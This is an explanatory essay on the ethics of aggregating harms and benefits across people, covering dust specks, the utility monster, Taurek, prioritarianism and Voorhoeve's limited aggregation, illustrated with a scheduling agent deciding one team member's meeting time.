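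The forum post *How bad is the torture option?* estimates how many specks would be as bad as the torture. It assumes ten moments of awareness per second and about twenty grades of discomfort, each twice as bad as the last, so that a moment of torture is 524,288 times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain about 16 billion such moments (the post has 1.5 billion, which is the number of seconds), so the torture is as bad as roughly 8 quadrillion specks, about a million times the number of people alive today. The inputs are guesses, but Yudkowsky's number of specks is so large that no realistic correction would make the torture worse than the specks in total.

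The case challenges addition's lack of a lower cut-off. A harm that nobody would remember a minute later still counts, and enough such harms will add up to more than any finite harm. Yudkowsky's post left the question open, but he later argued for choosing the torture. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) takes the same side in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

### The utility monster

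Nozick's counterexample, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), involves one creature with very large gains rather than many people with small claims. His utility monster gains far more wellbeing from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If the monster gains 100 from each meal and anyone else would gain 1, the sum is highest when the monster eats every meal and the others go hungry. Nozick found it unacceptable that morality could require us all to sacrifice ourselves to such a creature. He objected that a sum depends only on the size of the gains, and not on who gets them or how much they already have.

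Parfit called the utility monster a "deep impossibility". To outweigh the misery of several billion people, its life would have to be millions of times better than any human life, and we can't imagine such a life even dimly. An intuition about something we can't imagine is weak evidence against a theory. But this reply works only because the monster is so extreme. We can easily imagine someone who gets three times as much wellbeing from the same things as her colleagues do, and an agent that maximises total wellbeing would favour her too.

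### The separateness of persons

Rawls and Nozick both explained in general terms why adding across people goes wrong. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls noted that a person can rationally accept a loss now for a larger gain later. He argued that utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were stages of a single life, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons.

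To explain Nozick's version, Essential Scholars (2022) gives the example of someone who skips a party to study for an important exam. The person who gives something up also benefits. Nozick argued that a society isn't a larger person who can lose in one place and gain in another, so sacrificing one individual for the rest just "uses him and benefits the others". He concluded that "there is no justified sacrifice of some of us for others" (quoted in Pomona College's *Nozick on rights*).

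Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, splits the argument for aggregation into the claim that the goods of several people add up to a greater overall good and the claim that we must do whatever produces the most good. Nozick and John Taurek deny that such an overall good exists. Scanlon seems to accept that it exists but denies that it settles what we should do.

Utilitarians can reply that they don't need a social entity, because Harsanyi derived his sum from premises about what is good for each individual. Parfit's more radical reply was that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. On this view, the boundary between two lives is less deep than we usually assume, so it matters less whether a burden and a benefit go to the same person.

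Denying that there is an overall good can also seem to give the wrong answer. Henning imagines one starving castaway on one island, two on another, and a lifeboat that can reach only one of the islands. Most people would save the two. Taurek thought it permissible to save the one instead, even out of mere preference. Henning defends saving the two without adding up their wellbeing, by arguing that the castaways have an equal right to a say in the decision.

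Taken literally, Nozick's conclusion would also forbid the version of the meeting in which Ana loses only a little, and even a choice in which she loses one point to spare a colleague a loss of six. But he used it to support a constraint against aggression, and moving a meeting isn't aggression unless Ana has some right to her hour. A weaker form of the objection is much harder to dispute. Her colleagues' gains don't compensate Ana, so the rise in the team's total to 103 gives her no reason of her own to accept a 4.

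### Stepping down from a death to a headache

Norcross accepts that preventing enough headaches can justify one person's death. He defends the underlying ranking, that enough headaches are together worse than one death, with what is now usually called a spectrum argument. It moves from a death to a headache in small steps, each of which looks acceptable.

1. For every harm worse than a mild headache, there is a somewhat lesser harm such that some finite number of people suffering the lesser harm is worse than one person suffering the greater.
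2. The same rate of exchange holds for groups. If ten sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, ten thousand sprained ankles are worse than a thousand broken ones.
3. A finite series of such steps leads from death down to a mild headache.
4. "Worse than" is transitive, so a series of changes for the worse ends somewhere worse than it began.
5. Therefore, some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

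Premise 1 seems true of the mildest harms, because otherwise one mildly sprained ankle could be worse than billions of mild headaches. Norcross thinks it also holds for more serious harms, up to a severe mutilation that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. He doesn't state premise 2 separately, but his series needs it, because every step after the first compares two groups. If each step multiplies the number of people by ten, ten steps lead from one death to ten billion headaches.

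Someone could reject premise 1 by saying that death is special because it takes away everything a person has, so one death is worse than any number of lesser harms. This implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross finds a break further down the series even less plausible, since some lesser harm would then have to be worse than any number of harms just below it. Van Gils says the philosopher Dale Dorsey avoids the conclusion by treating some values as superior to others. But van Gils thinks this works only by exploiting vagueness about what makes a human life good.

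Another way to reject premise 1 is to call the death and the headaches incomparable, meaning that neither is worse and they aren't equally bad. Norcross replies that this doesn't justify the usual verdict that killing is wrong and letting the headaches continue is fine. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both options are wrong. If it is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both are permissible, including the killing.

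**Rejecting premise 4.** The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin deny that "better than" and "worse than" are transitive. Rachels devised an example, which Temkin developed, about pain within one very long life. It relies on three claims:

- It is better to have a given pain than one that is only slightly less intense but lasts twice as long.
- There is a range of pains from excruciating torture down to the discomfort of a hangnail.
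- A mild discomfort for the whole of one's life, however long, is better than two years of torture.

Imagine a series of lives in which the first contains two years of torture, and each later life contains pain that is slightly milder than in the life before but lasts twice as long. By the first claim, each life is worse than the one before, so if "worse than" is transitive, the hangnail life at the end is worse than the torture life at the beginning. The third claim contradicts this. The separateness of persons can't be the cause of the contradiction, because one person bears all the pain.

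Norcross uses a runaway trolley to illustrate a problem with giving up transitivity. The driver has three buttons, which lead to one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. Doing nothing brings about all three. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs and the broken legs are better than the headaches, but the headaches are better than the death. Whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better. A scheduling agent that ranked meeting times this way might have no best slot to choose, and if it compared them in pairs, its choice would depend on when it stopped comparing.

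Norcross prefers to reject the third claim about pain. With 24 doublings, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years. Two years of torture in a life that long take up about the same share of it as 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life, and nobody knows what 32 million years with a hangnail would be like. He adds that a life of tasteless food, a tedious job, bad relationships and a constant hangnail could be worse than a good life that includes two years of torture. If so, enough minor troubles can outweigh torture.

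He also gives a direct counterexample. Lisa lives for 1,000 years, two in torture and 998 in bliss. Bart lives for 100 years that are just as blissful, except that he always has a hangnail. Suppose these lives are equally worth choosing, because Lisa's is so much longer. Lisa then gets another 10,000 years of bliss, and Bart gets another 10,900 years with the hangnail. Suppose also that neither extension is preferable. Both have now lived 11,000 years, and Norcross concludes that neither has had the better life, though the third claim implies that Bart has. Temkin could reply that the comparison between whole lives doesn't have to follow from comparisons between their parts. Norcross assumes that it does, which is close to assuming that we may add up the parts.

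In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome similarly thinks that we shouldn't trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers of people, because nobody can really grasp what billions of people amount to. A million headaches and a billion headaches seem much the same to us, although a billion is a thousand times more. This weakens the dust specks case in particular. But utilitarians can't appeal to intuition about such numbers either, so they need something like the spectrum argument.

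### Speed limits

Norcross then argues that most of us already accept something very like trading a life for relief from headaches. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives every year, through fewer accidents and less pollution. The main benefit of higher limits is convenience, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose the lower limit. Anyone who does think so has to consider limits of 40 and 30, and then a ban on private cars.

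One possible difference is that the victims of a speed limit are unknown, and there may not even be a fact about who would have lived under a lower limit. Norcross imagines two prisoners who are due to die by gas at noon. A computer will pick a random number at the last second and spare one of them, but an official unplugs it and both die. The official didn't kill either prisoner in particular, but what the official did is as bad as killing one person.

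Norcross disputes the suggestion that the victims of faster roads consented by voting, choosing to travel or enjoying the roads. Only about 39% of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections. Children can't vote and often have no say in how they travel, and extra pollution may kill people who never go near a car. We also wouldn't feel much better about the headache case if the victim were one of the headache sufferers and got relief just before somebody killed her.

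It may also matter that a government which allows faster driving lets people die instead of killing them, and foresees the deaths without intending them. But if killing is only a hundred times worse than letting die, a hundred times as many headaches would justify killing. To rule out the trade completely, one intentional killing would have to be worse than letting any number of people die. Then it would be wrong to shoot one man to stop a bomb that would otherwise kill everyone on Earth, including him. Fred also doesn't kill the baby or intend her death when he leaves her to drown.

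Norcross is less convincing about risk. He answers the objection that higher speed limits only *probably* kill people by saying that we would mind the headache case just as much if the victim had a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving. But her chance of dying would still be 99.9%, while each driver's risk is tiny, even if it is nearly certain that somebody will die. Drivers can reasonably accept a tiny risk in return for faster journeys, but Jones is not offered such an exchange. Norcross (1998) addresses this in *Great harms from small benefits grow* by arguing directly from small risks of death.

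Public policy doesn't always weigh safety against other benefits by adding them up. Keating notes that American environmental, health and safety rules commonly require more precaution than is efficient. So the speed-limit argument makes it hard to hold that no amount of convenience can justify a death, but it doesn't show that a total utilitarian's rate of exchange between the two is right.

### Effects too small to notice

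Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows why it is wrong to count each dust speck as zero. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

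If we count an imperceptible effect as zero, each torturer has done no harm and the total harm is zero, even though a thousand people are in agony. Parfit thought that a pain can get worse by an amount too small for the person feeling it to notice. He added that even if no single act harms anyone, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Norcross uses a puzzle by Warren Quinn to defend the idea of unnoticed harm. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. Quinn claimed that the man is just as comfortable at each setting as at the one before. Norcross replies that the man isn't screaming at 0 and is screaming at 1,000, so at least one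 step must have changed something. That step may only have made it unclear whether he was screaming, but this is still a change, and his comfort may have declined with it.

A supervising agent can make the same mistake with a schedule. Suppose Ana's meeting starts at 10:40 p.m. and the agent moves it five minutes later every week. If the agent counts each five-minute shift as harmless, it will never record any harm, even though the meeting starts at 3 a.m. after a year.

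These cases leave the question of the dust specks open. In Parfit's case and in Ana's, small effects accumulate on one person until they are badly off. In Yudkowsky's, each speck goes to a different person, and only the torture victim would suffer anything serious. Someone can therefore consistently count every small effect on a person and still deny that small effects on different people add up to something worse than torture.

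### Which counterexamples arise in a team of ten

When nine people each gain $g$, a total utilitarian will impose a loss on the tenth only if it is smaller than $9g$. The headache and dust speck cases therefore can't arise in a team of ten, because nine headaches are far less bad than a death or fifty years of torture. On the scale in *How bad is the torture option?*, where each grade of discomfort is twice as bad as the last, nine people's discomfort can outweigh one person's discomfort three grades higher, which is eight times as bad, but not four grades higher, which is sixteen times as bad. When a company chooses one default setting for a hundred thousand users, small gains to most of them can add up to outweigh a much more severe loss to one.

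The team's meeting is a much milder version of the transmitter room case. When Ana's loss is large, she stands to lose six times as much as any colleague stands to gain, whereas for Jones the ratio might be a million to one. Adding up is less obviously wrong in Ana's case, since a gain of 1 isn't trivial next to a loss of 6. But Broome's doubts don't help the utilitarian here, because we can easily picture nine people who each have a slightly better week and one who has to get up at three in the morning.

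The utility monster has an everyday counterpart that doesn't depend on large numbers. Suppose the agent has ten hours of free time to share out each week among Ben and his nine colleagues. Ben gains 3 units of wellbeing from every hour, and each colleague gains 1. Giving everyone an hour produces 12 units in total, while giving Ben all ten hours produces 30, so a total utilitarian gives them all to Ben. Ben's tenth hour would probably do less for him than his first, and once another hour was worth less than 1 to him, his colleagues would start to get some. But he would still get more than they do for as long as the agent believed that he enjoys free time more. The agent's only evidence for that might be how strongly he words his requests.

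## Can the agent avoid adding, or give extra weight to the worst off?

A designer who finds those verdicts unacceptable can have the agent refuse to combine different people's gains at all. A milder change is to keep combining them but give the same gain more weight when it goes to someone badly off.

### Tossing a coin

The philosopher John Taurek defended refusing to add in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). Six people are in danger, and a rescuer can save either five of them or just the sixth. Taurek would flip a coin, even if there were fifty people on one side. "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" he asks in a passage quoted in *Save the Five*. Many readers take him to mean that the rescuer has a duty to give equal chances, but Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his position was weaker.

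Taurek's main reason is that each of the five stands to lose a life, as the sixth does, and none of them loses more because four others are dying too. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as a distinction between losses *to* people, which don't sum, and the loss *of* people, which Taurek thinks we must not consider because it treats them like objects. With objects the number matters, so a curator who can carry out either five vases or one will take the five. Taurek also doubts that saving the five is simply better. It is better for the five and worse for the sixth, and he sees no other point of view from which to compare the outcomes.

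A second argument starts from what the people involved may do. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs it with a case in which we can save either X's life or Y's arm. If the choice were Y's, he would be allowed to save his own arm. What we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do, so it can't be true that we ought to save X's life. This proves more than most critics of aggregation want. Ana's colleagues may be allowed to prefer their own better week to her sleep, and then the agent wouldn't have to spare her even in the large-cost version. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and Y could block the argument, and an obvious one is that the arm is Y's own. People may give their own interests some extra weight, but a scheduling agent has no stake in the meeting time, so that permission doesn't apply to it.

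In the version where everyone has one point at stake, an agent that follows Taurek could toss a coin. The nine would then have the same chance as Ana, and so would nine hundred people in their place. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) accepts that no one's loss is larger because others suffer it too, but argues that the additional people's losses should still count for something.

*Save the Five* argues against flipping a coin from the premise that we ought to raise a person's chance of rescue whenever this makes no difference to anyone else. Taurek's followers should find this premise hard to deny. Suppose a die rolled yesterday has sent one of the six people to a small island and the other five to a big one, and nobody knows the result. Each person has a 5/6 chance of being on the big island, so if we consider any one of them alone, we should send the boat there rather than to the small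 island. Making that choice for all six means sending the boat to the five.

Taurek could accept this and still toss a coin once we know who is where. He allowed that people who jointly own a rescue boat might agree in advance to save the larger number, since this gives each of them the best chance of being saved. By the same reasoning, a team could adopt "go with the majority" as a scheduling policy before anyone knew who would end up abroad, but Ana's agent is deciding when it already knows where she lives.

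### Comparing people two at a time

Most critics of aggregation want the agent to side with the person who has the strongest individual complaint. The agent would compare people in pairs and never weigh a group's combined complaint against one person's. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* discusses Thomas Nagel's account, in which the decision-maker should come as close as possible to seeing the problem from everyone's point of view at once. In the large-cost version, Ana has 6 points at stake and each of her nine colleagues has 1. Her complaint is stronger than each of theirs, so the agent would side with her even if she had nine thousand such colleagues.

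The small-cost version produces nine ties, so the method needs a way to take numbers into account when claims are equal. Frances Kamm proposed one, which Henning explains with his castaways, A on one island and B and C on the other. A's claim balances B's, so if they were the only two, the rescuer could go to either island. But nothing balances C's claim, so it breaks the tie, and the rescuer should save B and C. Scanlon argued similarly that C could reasonably reject a principle under which her presence made no difference.

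Michael Otsuka replied that this brings aggregation back. If we compare people one pair at a time, A ties with B and A ties with C, so nothing breaks the tie. C's claim can break it only if we count it together with B's, and then two claims are outweighing one. Henning finds the objection convincing and reports that Kamm later accepted it. Kamm's *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005) examines the different conceptions of pairwise comparison behind these arguments.

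Kamm gave another argument, which relies on a Pareto principle and on swapping equivalents. Saving B and C is better than saving B alone. Saving B alone is as good as saving A. So saving B and C is better than saving A. This combines people's interests in a much weaker sense than a sum does, since it doesn't determine how many small losses equal a large one. Taurek would reject the second step, because he doesn't think one stranger's survival and another's are equally good from some neutral standpoint. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices.

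*On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, shows that pairwise comparison has a consistency problem of its own by turning it into an exact rule. A person's complaint about one of two options is how far it falls short of the option that is better for that person, after we transform the wellbeing levels so that gains to the worse off count for more. Under this rule, the better option is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. If the largest complaints tie, the second largest decide, and so on.

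With untransformed levels, this rule moves the meeting in the small-cost version. The largest complaint is 1 either way, but only Ana complains if the meeting moves, and nine people complain if it stays. If we take square roots first, Ana's complaint is √10 − √9 = 0.162 and each colleague's is √11 − √10 = 0.154, so there is no tie and the meeting stays, however many colleagues there are. A tie-breaker for equal claims therefore rarely helps an agent with realistic data, because measured claims are hardly ever exactly equal.

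Now take three slots and three people, again with square roots. Monday gives them 1, 1 and 15; Tuesday gives them 1, 0 and 17; and Wednesday gives them 0, 0 and 25.

- Monday is better than Tuesday, because the largest complaints are 0.25 and 1.
- Tuesday is better than Wednesday, at 0.88 against 1.
- Wednesday is better than Monday, at 1 against 1.13.

The agent has no best slot. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider this a decisive fault because they treat the requirement to avoid such cycles as nearly uncontroversial.

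### Letting the team vote

Henning argues that the rescuer should save the larger number because the castaways have an equal right to a say in the decision. The boat can't go to both islands, but the castaways can have equal influence over where it goes. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation would clearly benefit the patient, and Henning thinks a rescuer similarly owes it to the castaways to follow their decision.

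He argues that equal influence requires majority rule, and cites a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that

- always gives a single verdict;
- ignores who cast which vote;
- treats both options alike;
- lets one voter who shifts towards an option settle the matter, if the group was tied or already leaning that way.

If the castaways vote for their own islands, B and C outvote A. The captain has counted votes, but Henning doesn't think the number of votes makes it right to save the two. Suppose the captain ignores the radio and heads for the larger group, then learns that the castaways had voted for this anyway. Henning thinks the captain has wronged all three. If they had voted for a coin toss, the captain should have tossed a coin.

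Voting is practical for a scheduling agent because it can usually ask people. But a simple headcount goes nine to one against Ana whether the meeting interrupts her dinner or her sleep. Henning suggests weighting votes by what each person has at stake, and giving no vote to people whose stakes are comparatively trivial. If everyone still gets a vote when Ana's sleep is at stake, nine votes of weight 1 beat her vote of weight 6, which is the same comparison a utilitarian would make. The two methods can give different results when people don't vote for their own interests. If five colleagues vote to spare Ana, the weighted count is 11 to 4 and the meeting stays at its current time, although moving it would still raise total wellbeing.

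When people can't be asked, Henning thinks we should go by our best estimate of how they would vote. If your friend's house is on fire and you know she would choose to save her stamp collection over her diary, you should tell the firefighters to save the stamps, even if you are sure she would be better off with the diary. An agent that follows Henning therefore has to predict votes as well as wellbeing. He says his argument covers only helping people, not actively harming some to help a larger number, so it fits a meeting that already takes place at three in the morning better than a proposal to move a meeting to that time.

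With three or more slots, the one with the most first-choice votes may be unpopular. In Henning's example, five people favour X, four favour Y and four favour Z, so X wins even though the other eight all rank it last. Some philosophers prefer to draw one ballot at random, which would give Ana a one-in-ten chance of getting her way. Henning replies that if chances matter, people should be able to vote on the chances themselves, and then a single voter can manipulate the result. Suppose nine people's votes are averaged, and eight vote for a 90% chance of the late slot. If the ninth wants 80%, she can get exactly that by voting for 0%.

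### Five rules for favouring the worst off

The other approach keeps a welfare function but changes its form. The wellbeing levels under option $x$, from lowest to highest, are $W_{(1)}(x) \le W_{(2)}(x) \le \dots \le W_{(n)}(x)$.

- **Maximin** ranks options by the lowest level, $\min_i W_i(x)$.
- **Leximin** does the same, but if the lowest levels tie it compares the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on.
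- **Prioritarianism** ranks options by $\sum_i g(W_i(x))$, where $g$ always rises but rises more slowly at higher levels. In mathematical terms, $g$ is concave.
- **The Nash product** is $\prod_i W_i(x)$, or $\prod_i [W_i(x) - d_i]$ if we measure each person's gain over a baseline $d_i$.
- **A rank-weighted sum** is $\sum_k w_k W_{(k)}(x)$, with the largest weight on the lowest position and smaller weights further up.

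Prioritarianism is a claim about moral importance. The levels in the meeting example measure wellbeing, so they already reflect the fact that an extra hundred dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off on top of that.

The Nash product of wellbeing levels is a special case of prioritarianism. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of everyone's levels, so it ranks options exactly as a prioritarian with $g = \log$ does.

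Fleurbaey and colleagues describe two sets of rank weights. The Gini weights are the odd numbers, so for ten people they fall from 19 for the worst off to 1 for the best off. The geometric Gini weights double at each step down, from 1 for the best off to 512 for the worst off.

| Rule | Meeting stays | Moves, small cost | Moves, large cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Square-root prioritarianism | 31.62 | 32.85 | 31.85 |
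| Nash product (logarithm) | 23.03 | 23.78 | 22.97 |
| Gini weights | 1,000 | 1,062 | 967 |
| Geometric Gini weights | 10,230 | 10,229 | 7,669 |

Maximin keeps the meeting at its current time even if moving it would only make Ana's dinner slightly late and would benefit a million colleagues. Leximin gives the same result, because the lowest wellbeing levels under the two options are not equal. The two rules differ if another time leaves Ana at 10 and raises the others to 11. Maximin ranks that time no higher than the current one, while leximin ranks it higher.

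An agent using the square-root prioritarian rule moves the meeting in both versions. With the Nash product or the Gini weights, it moves the meeting when Ana's loss is small but not when her loss is large, which is probably the answer many people want. With the geometric weights, it doesn't move the meeting even when her loss is small, though the margin is narrow. Ana's lost point has a weight of 512, and the nine points her colleagues gain have a total weight of 511.

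These results use 0 as the baseline for the Nash product. If the baseline is instead each person's present level, Ana's factor is negative whenever she loses anything. Nash bargaining considers only options that leave everyone at or above the baseline, so every team member then has a veto.

To follow any of these five rules, the agent also has to know how well off people are, which it didn't need to know to calculate the sum. If Ana started at 17 and fell to 11 while the others rose from 10 to 11, maximin would move the meeting, because the people who gain start out worst off.

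### How much priority?

The square root and the logarithm both favour the worse off, yet they give different answers in the large-cost version. They belong to a family of functions that economists often use,

$$g(w) = \frac{w^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

with the logarithm taking the place of the formula when $\eta = 1$. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the priority. At 0 the rule is the plain sum, at 0.5 it ranks options as the square root does, and as $\eta$ grows without limit the rule approaches maximin. In the large-cost version, the decision changes when $\eta$ is about 0.87. In the small-cost version, the meeting moves until $\eta$ reaches about 21.6. "Give priority to the worst off" is therefore not yet an instruction that an agent can follow, because the result depends on a number that the phrase leaves open.

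The agent could choose $\eta$ using Harsanyi's link between inequality and risk. It would ask people what guaranteed level of wellbeing would be as good for them as an even chance of 4 or 16. Someone with $\eta = 0$ will answer 10, someone who uses the square root will answer 9, and someone who uses the logarithm will answer 8. If the team's answers cluster around 8, the agent has a reason to use logarithms. But this assumes we can measure wellbeing independently of people's attitudes to risk. It also treats a trade-off between two people like a gamble within one life, and anyone who thinks the separateness of persons matters will object.

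A designer could instead fit $\eta$ to judgements about simple trade-offs. A tiny gain to someone at 4 counts about 1.66 times as much as the same gain to someone at 11 with the square root, and 2.75 times as much with the logarithm. People may have firmer views about such ratios than about exponents. The judgements should come from cases other than Ana's, because a designer who picks the logarithm *because* it lets Ana sleep has already decided her case without the formula.

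An advantage of the Nash product is that the agent doesn't have to know how Ana's unit compares with Ben's. Doubling all of Ana's numbers doubles the product for every option, so the ranking stays the same, whereas doubling them reversed the result of the plain sum. But the ranking can change depending on where each scale starts. Adding 2 to everyone's level under every option in the large-cost version makes the product 12¹⁰ (about 61.9 billion) for staying and 6 × 13⁹ (about 63.6 billion) for moving. The agent now moves the meeting, although nobody's gain or loss has changed. A satisfaction survey that runs from 1 to 10 has no natural zero, so someone has to decide what a level of 0 means before the products can be meaningfully compared.

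### The two tyrannies

However large $\eta$ is, prioritarianism doesn't solve Scanlon's problem about Jones and the World Cup. Suppose Ana falls from 10 to 4 and each of $N$ colleagues rises from 10 to 10.01, an improvement they would barely notice. A prioritarian agent moves the meeting when

$$N > \frac{g(10) - g(4)}{g(10.01) - g(10)}.$$

The denominator is small but never zero, so some number of colleagues is always enough. Giving more priority to the worst off only raises that number, from 601 with the plain sum to 736 with the square root and 917 with the logarithm. With the Nash product, however, no gains to others can make up for one person's level of zero, because the whole product is then zero. This protects people at the very bottom of the scale but doesn't help Ana, who is at 4.

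Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, proved that a better choice of $g$ can't solve the problem. They considered rankings that are transitive and meet five conditions, which Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, restates:

- *Minimal non-aggregation.* For some large gain and some smaller loss, it makes things no worse to give the worst-off person the gain and impose the loss on the best off, however many of them there are. This has to hold only if the person who gains stays below some low level and the people who lose stay above some high one.
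- *Minimal aggregation.* For at least one size of population, it makes things no worse if one person loses and everyone else gains, provided that the loss is small enough and the gains are large enough.
- *Replication invariance.* Copying the whole population any number of times doesn't change how two options compare.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everyone is better off, the outcome is better.
- *Pigou–Dalton.* It makes things no worse to transfer wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one, if the total stays the same and the first person doesn't end up below the second.

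No ranking meets all five conditions. If we drop only minimal aggregation, we have to give full priority to the worst off, even when a tiny gain to them means large losses for any number of other people. This is called the tyranny of non-aggregation. The opposite result, the tyranny of aggregation, is that tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst off.

A related proof by Fleurbaey and colleagues shows where the conflict comes from. It uses slightly different versions of the first two conditions and doesn't need Pareto or Pigou–Dalton. Their example has 500 people, whom we can imagine as a company of 100 five-person teams. Each team has one person at 0 and four at 200. Suppose we accept that raising one badly-off person by 3 justifies taking 1 point from each of the 400 who are well off. If we do this once for each of the 100 people at the bottom, every step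 is an improvement, and each team ends up with one person at 3 and four at 100.

Each team has gone from one person at 0 and four at 200 to one at 3 and four at 100. If a gain of 3 points for one person doesn't justify a loss of 100 points for each of four others, that change is for the worse. By replication invariance, it is also for the worse when all 100 teams make it together. So a series of improvements has left the company in a worse state. A supervising agent could do this by granting requests one at a time, since each request takes only one point from each well-off person and nobody approves the total loss.

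In this proof, the sum and every prioritarian rule with a fixed $g$ violate the non-aggregation condition, while maximin and leximin violate the aggregation condition. The rule that compares complaints in pairs satisfies both, but it produces cyclic rankings.

### Letting the size of the group matter

Geometric Gini weights also satisfy both conditions, but they violate replication invariance. With two people, they rank levels of 3 and 10 above 5 and 5, by 16 to 15. With two copies of each person, they reverse the order, by 75 to 66. The rule becomes more averse to inequality as the group grows, because the weight on the lowest position is greater than all the others combined. Fleurbaey and colleagues say this might make sense, since more people are at a disadvantage in the larger group, but they find replication invariance too plausible to give up comfortably. They also consider requiring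 aggregation only when those who gain are below some level of wellbeing.

Sakamoto objects that weights of this kind favour the worst off too much in large groups, even when they fall by only 1% from one rank to the next. His example applies these weights to the square roots of people's wellbeing. In a population of a million, one person falls from 100 to 90, 999 people stay at 100, and the other 999,000 rise from 100 to 300. The rule counts this as worse overall, because people above about the thousandth position from the bottom get almost no weight. This would be a strange rule for an agent to use when choosing a default setting for a large company.

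He proposes a rule that responds to the *proportion* of people who gain:

$$V(x) = \lambda \sum_{i:\,W_i(x)<\theta} \big[W_i(x) - \theta\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_i(x).$$

The first part adds up how far people fall below a threshold $\theta$, and the second is the average level. In general, $\lambda$ may depend on population size. With $\theta = 9$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ for Ana's team, leaving the meeting where it is scores 8. Moving it scores 8.64 in the small-cost version, where nobody falls below 9, and 7.24 in the large-cost version. Adding more colleagues who each gain a point can't reverse the large-cost result, because the average would still rise by less than 1.

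The rule still allows a terrible loss to one person if everyone else gains enough. Sakamoto gives a case with $\lambda = 0.2$ and a threshold of 0, in which the rule lets one person fall from 0 to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200. He suggests capping how much high levels of wellbeing can contribute, but admits that large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

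Sakamoto's rule also violates replication invariance, so an agent's decision for one team can depend on how many other teams it manages. Suppose the late slot takes Ana to 4 but lifts each of her nine colleagues to 13. With the same threshold of 9, moving the meeting scores 8.68 and staying scores 8, so the agent moves it. If the agent schedules two identical teams, each with its own Ana, moving both meetings scores 7.68, moving one scores 7.84, and moving neither scores 8. The agent then leaves both meetings where they are, and Ana gets to sleep.

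## Can small stakes be set aside when one person has much to lose?

Prioritarianism lets enough tiny gains outweigh Ana's sleep, while maximin puts even her dinner ahead of the claims of any number of colleagues. Limited aggregation is meant to avoid both results by letting an agent add up weaker claims against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Scanlon suggested a view like this after presenting his case of Jones in the transmitter room, and Voorhoeve developed it into a principle he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014).

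### Measure, compare, drop, add

For a choice between two options, the principle works as a procedure.

1. Measure everyone's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain or lose, and also the worse off that person would otherwise be.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest one that competes with it. Two claims compete if the agent can't satisfy both.
3. Drop every claim that is too weak by comparison. The claims that remain are the *relevant* ones.
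4. Add up the relevant claims on each side and choose the option with the larger total.

Person $i$'s claim counts when $c_i \ge t\,c^*$, where $c_i$ is the strength of that claim, $c^*$ is the strength of the strongest competing claim and $t$ is the threshold.

Suppose the strength of a claim is the size of the person's stake. In the large-cost version of the meeting, Ana stands to lose 6 and each of her nine colleagues stands to gain 1. If a claim must be at least one fifth as strong as the strongest competing claim to count, a gain must be at least 1.2. The colleagues' gains are too small, so the meeting stays where it is however many colleagues Ana has. If the threshold is one tenth, a gain need only be 0.6, so the nine gains count, and their total of 9 outweighs Ana's loss of 6. In the small-cost version, all ten claims are equally strong, so they all count and the meeting moves at either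 threshold. A gain of 0.01 doesn't count against Ana's loss of 6 at either threshold, however many people receive it.

Voorhoeve's own measure of strength also depends on how badly off people are. If strength is measured with logarithms, Ana's claim is 0.916 and each colleague's is 0.095, just over a tenth of hers. At a threshold of one tenth, the nine colleagues' claims therefore count, but their total of 0.858 is less than Ana's 0.916.

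With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in one person's loss can reverse the decision. If the threshold is one fifth, the nine gains outweigh Ana's loss by 9 to 5 when she loses exactly 5, but when she loses 5.01, none of them count and the meeting doesn't move. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) mentions a proposal by the philosopher Alec Walen to avoid this jump by letting a claim's weight decline gradually to zero. Suppose the weight falls in a straight line, from full for a claim as strong as the strongest to zero for a claim a tenth as strong. The nine gains then count for only 0.67 in total against Ana's loss of 6, and the meeting would move only if she lost less than about 2.7.

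### Whose wish can we sympathize with?

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) tries to explain why a claim should count against one person's loss and not against another's. He starts from two ways of treating people as equals. One is to treat ten equally strong claims as ten times as important as one. The other is pairwise comparison, which always favors the stronger claim. He thinks both are part of morality, so an agent should satisfy as many claims as it can without departing too far from the pairwise verdicts.

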